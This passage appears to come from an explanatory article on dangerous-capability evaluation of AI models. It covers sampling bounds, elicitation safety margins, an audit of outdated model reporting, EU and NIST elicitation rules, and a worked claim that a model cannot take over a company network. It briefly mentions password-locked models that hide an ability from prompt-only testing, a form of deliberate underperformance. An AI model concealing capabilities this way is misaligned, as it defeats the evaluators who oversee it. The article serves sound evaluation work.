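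For averages, the news is fairly good. Evaluators can estimate an average from random samples without knowing anything about how the model works. They may also want the averages for *m* different settings, such as questions from doctors, nurses and patients. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to *m*. If they share many of the same questions in different proportions, one pool of questions can serve them all, and the number of tests needed grows at most as

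(1 + *V*) × log(*m* / *δ*) / *ε*²

Here *ε* is the error the evaluator will accept, *δ* is the allowed chance of exceeding it, and *V* measures how poorly a single pool covers all the settings. With *δ* at 5% and *V* unchanged, going from 10 settings to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests, whereas the same increase would multiply it by at least 100 if each setting were tested separately.

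Claims that a model succeeds on every task are harder to test. Suppose a model should answer each of 2⁴⁰ questions (about 1.1 trillion) correctly but gets a run of 1,001 neighbouring questions wrong. If an evaluator tries a million questions and the run could be anywhere, the chance of finding even one wrong answer is below 0.1%. Wu and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no evaluator can reliably tell perfect performance from performance with many errors without an enormous number of tests. Their proof covers simple logical circuits. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not proved it.

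A claim that no prompt can bring out an ability has the same form. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the password-locked models would have had to guess the password. Training the models requires more access than Wu and colleagues allow their evaluator.

They also point out that the limit disappears if the evaluator knows enough about how the model can go wrong. For some mathematical functions, any wrong version disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the error less than one time in a thousand. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models, so a claim that a capability is absent should give a rate over a stated range of tasks and prompts.

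### Safety margins

Statistical bounds do not cover better elicitation, so evaluators sometimes add a safety margin for it. In the simplest version, they treat a model as below a danger threshold *τ* only if

*S* + *M* < *τ*

where *S* is the measured score, or its upper bound, and *M* is the margin. The difficulty is choosing *M*. METR looked at how much known improvements had helped GPT-4, including 8 points from better scaffolds. Such gains are a good guide only if later methods, models and tasks resemble the ones in the experiment.

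Results from other tests suggest that a fixed margin for better elicitation can be far too small. Suppose an evaluator had tested a model that was already post-trained and had used METR's 8 points as the margin for better scaffolds, a use METR did not propose. The margin would have been about 21 points too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored 29 points higher with the best public scaffold than with a simple one. It would have covered the 4-point gap on that benchmark in early 2026, but not the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed the harness.

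These comparisons are rough, and nobody set the margin before the results were known. There seems to be no published case of an evaluator setting a margin in advance and later reporting whether the best score anyone got from the model stayed within it. Without such checks, a margin is a guess, though it is usually more accurate than assuming a margin of zero.

An evaluator could use earlier models to estimate how much a new model's score might rise after its original test. For each earlier model, the evaluator would record the gap between its original score and the best score anyone obtained from it over the next six months. If the new model is comparable to *n* earlier ones, the chance that its gap is no larger than the largest of theirs is at least *n* / (*n* + 1). That minimum is 80% with four earlier models and 95% with 19. The calculation fails if the new model differs in some important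 way, such as being the first to benefit from a new kind of scaffold.

The margin should also depend on who might use the model. UK AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and available computing power. A margin large enough for a lone amateur could be far too small for a government.

### Saying which model was tested

A carefully limited result loses much of its value if the published summary leaves out the limits. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They kept 18,574 records from 112,303 search results and used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of the evaluation.

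The median paper's models were 10.45 index points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. This median covers 12,668 papers, but Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate when the evaluation took place, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave a date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the figure for the whole literature could be higher than 3.52. Still, the large difference between the two medians is a reason not to rely heavily on 10.45.

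The wording of conclusions is a more serious problem for absence claims. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a class. In their invented example, a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell how narrow the test was. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts state whether reasoning was on.

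Gringras and Salahshoor multiply several losses to illustrate how missing features might compound, and arrive at about 12% of a leading model's performance. This number deserves little weight because, as they acknowledge, four of the factors also involve a change of model and the calculation treats the losses as independent. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that one good setting can make another almost irrelevant.

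They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they want journals to enforce. They want funders to make grants conditional on this disclosure and to pay for access to better models. Disclosure would let readers see what a claim covers, but it would not make the test a good one.

Gringras and Salahshoor say they did not rerun any of the evaluations and do not know whether a newer model with better settings would have passed, or whether any particular abstract is wrong. Their audit supports the complaint that many papers claim more than they tested, but it does not estimate how many failures would turn into successes.

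### What official rules require

The European Union has the more demanding rules. The safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could enforce the Act against them from 2 August 2026. The chapter's drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

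The code says that appropriate measures will often require developers to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Its Appendix 3.2 applies this to elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the appendix as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation". The methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing the amount of computation, the scaffold, the tools and the prompts. The international network adds that Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity, where external validity means that results carry over to real conditions.

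"State of the art" is a useful standard because it rises as methods improve, so a developer can't keep relying on an old prompt when newer ones elicit more. But it doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough. Two experts could disagree about which scaffold is the best available, or whether another month of work would matter. "Conclusively" is a very high bar, since tests alone can't rule out that an untried method would elicit the capability.

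The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, offers developers "voluntary guidelines" in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft warns that performance on one task "may not provide reliable evidence" about performance on others, even when the tasks seem related. It also says that organisations may be unable to simulate a real attacker's time, resources and expertise. Both warnings apply when evaluators infer that a model is harmless because it failed a test.

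In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft on automated benchmarks, also for voluntary use, covering how to choose tests, run them and report the results. According to the international network, which based much of its own advice on this draft, the draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". NIST published another draft in August, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments.

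### One claim written out in full

Suppose a developer wants to say that its model cannot take over a small company's computer network. The table gives an invented version of the claim that a test could count against:

| Part | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 3.2, in a form trained not to refuse |
| Tasks | Taking control of simulated company networks from a private pool of 1,000, all of which human experts have solved |
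| Methods | Three scaffolds, ten prompts in each, and fine-tuning on 50 worked solutions; evaluators choose the best combination on 60 networks and test it on 299 others |
| Budget | 50 million tokens and one attempt per network |
| Threshold | A 5% success rate |
| Result | No successes on the 299 networks, so the rate with these methods is below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Margin | A factor of five for better methods |
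| Expiry | Six months after the test, or earlier if the developer changes the model |
| Defeating result | Before expiry, anyone gets Model M to take over at least 10 of 100 unused networks from the pool, within the budget and without giving it the solutions |

The claim is that nobody will find a way in the next six months to make this version of Model M take over more than 5% of such networks with 50 million tokens per network.

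If the model never succeeds on the 60 tuning networks either, the evaluators can choose the combination that completes the most steps of the attack. They should also run the harness on a few easy networks that the model has already solved, since 299 failures in a broken harness would not be evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The margin is the weakest part of the claim. The 5% threshold is five times the 1% bound, and the factor of five needs evidence. Suppose we have a record of 19 comparable models whose success rates rose at most fivefold within six months. Real gains can be larger, as on MultiArith, where eight worked examples raised the score to 5.3 times the plain prompt's score. Even with a good record, the bound and the margin each have up to a 5% chance of failing, so the whole claim has up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

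If the model takes over even one of the 299 networks, the developer can't base this claim on the test, although the true rate might still be below 1%. The claim is later defeated if the model takes over at least ten networks out of 100, because a model with a true rate of 5% would do that by luck less than 3% of the time.

Suppose that three months later somebody builds a much better scaffold, and with it Model M takes over 14 of 100 unused networks. The developer can't reply that the scaffold didn't exist when it tested the model, because the margin was supposed to cover new methods. But a critic can't refute the claim just by saying that some scaffold might work; the model has to have taken over ten networks.
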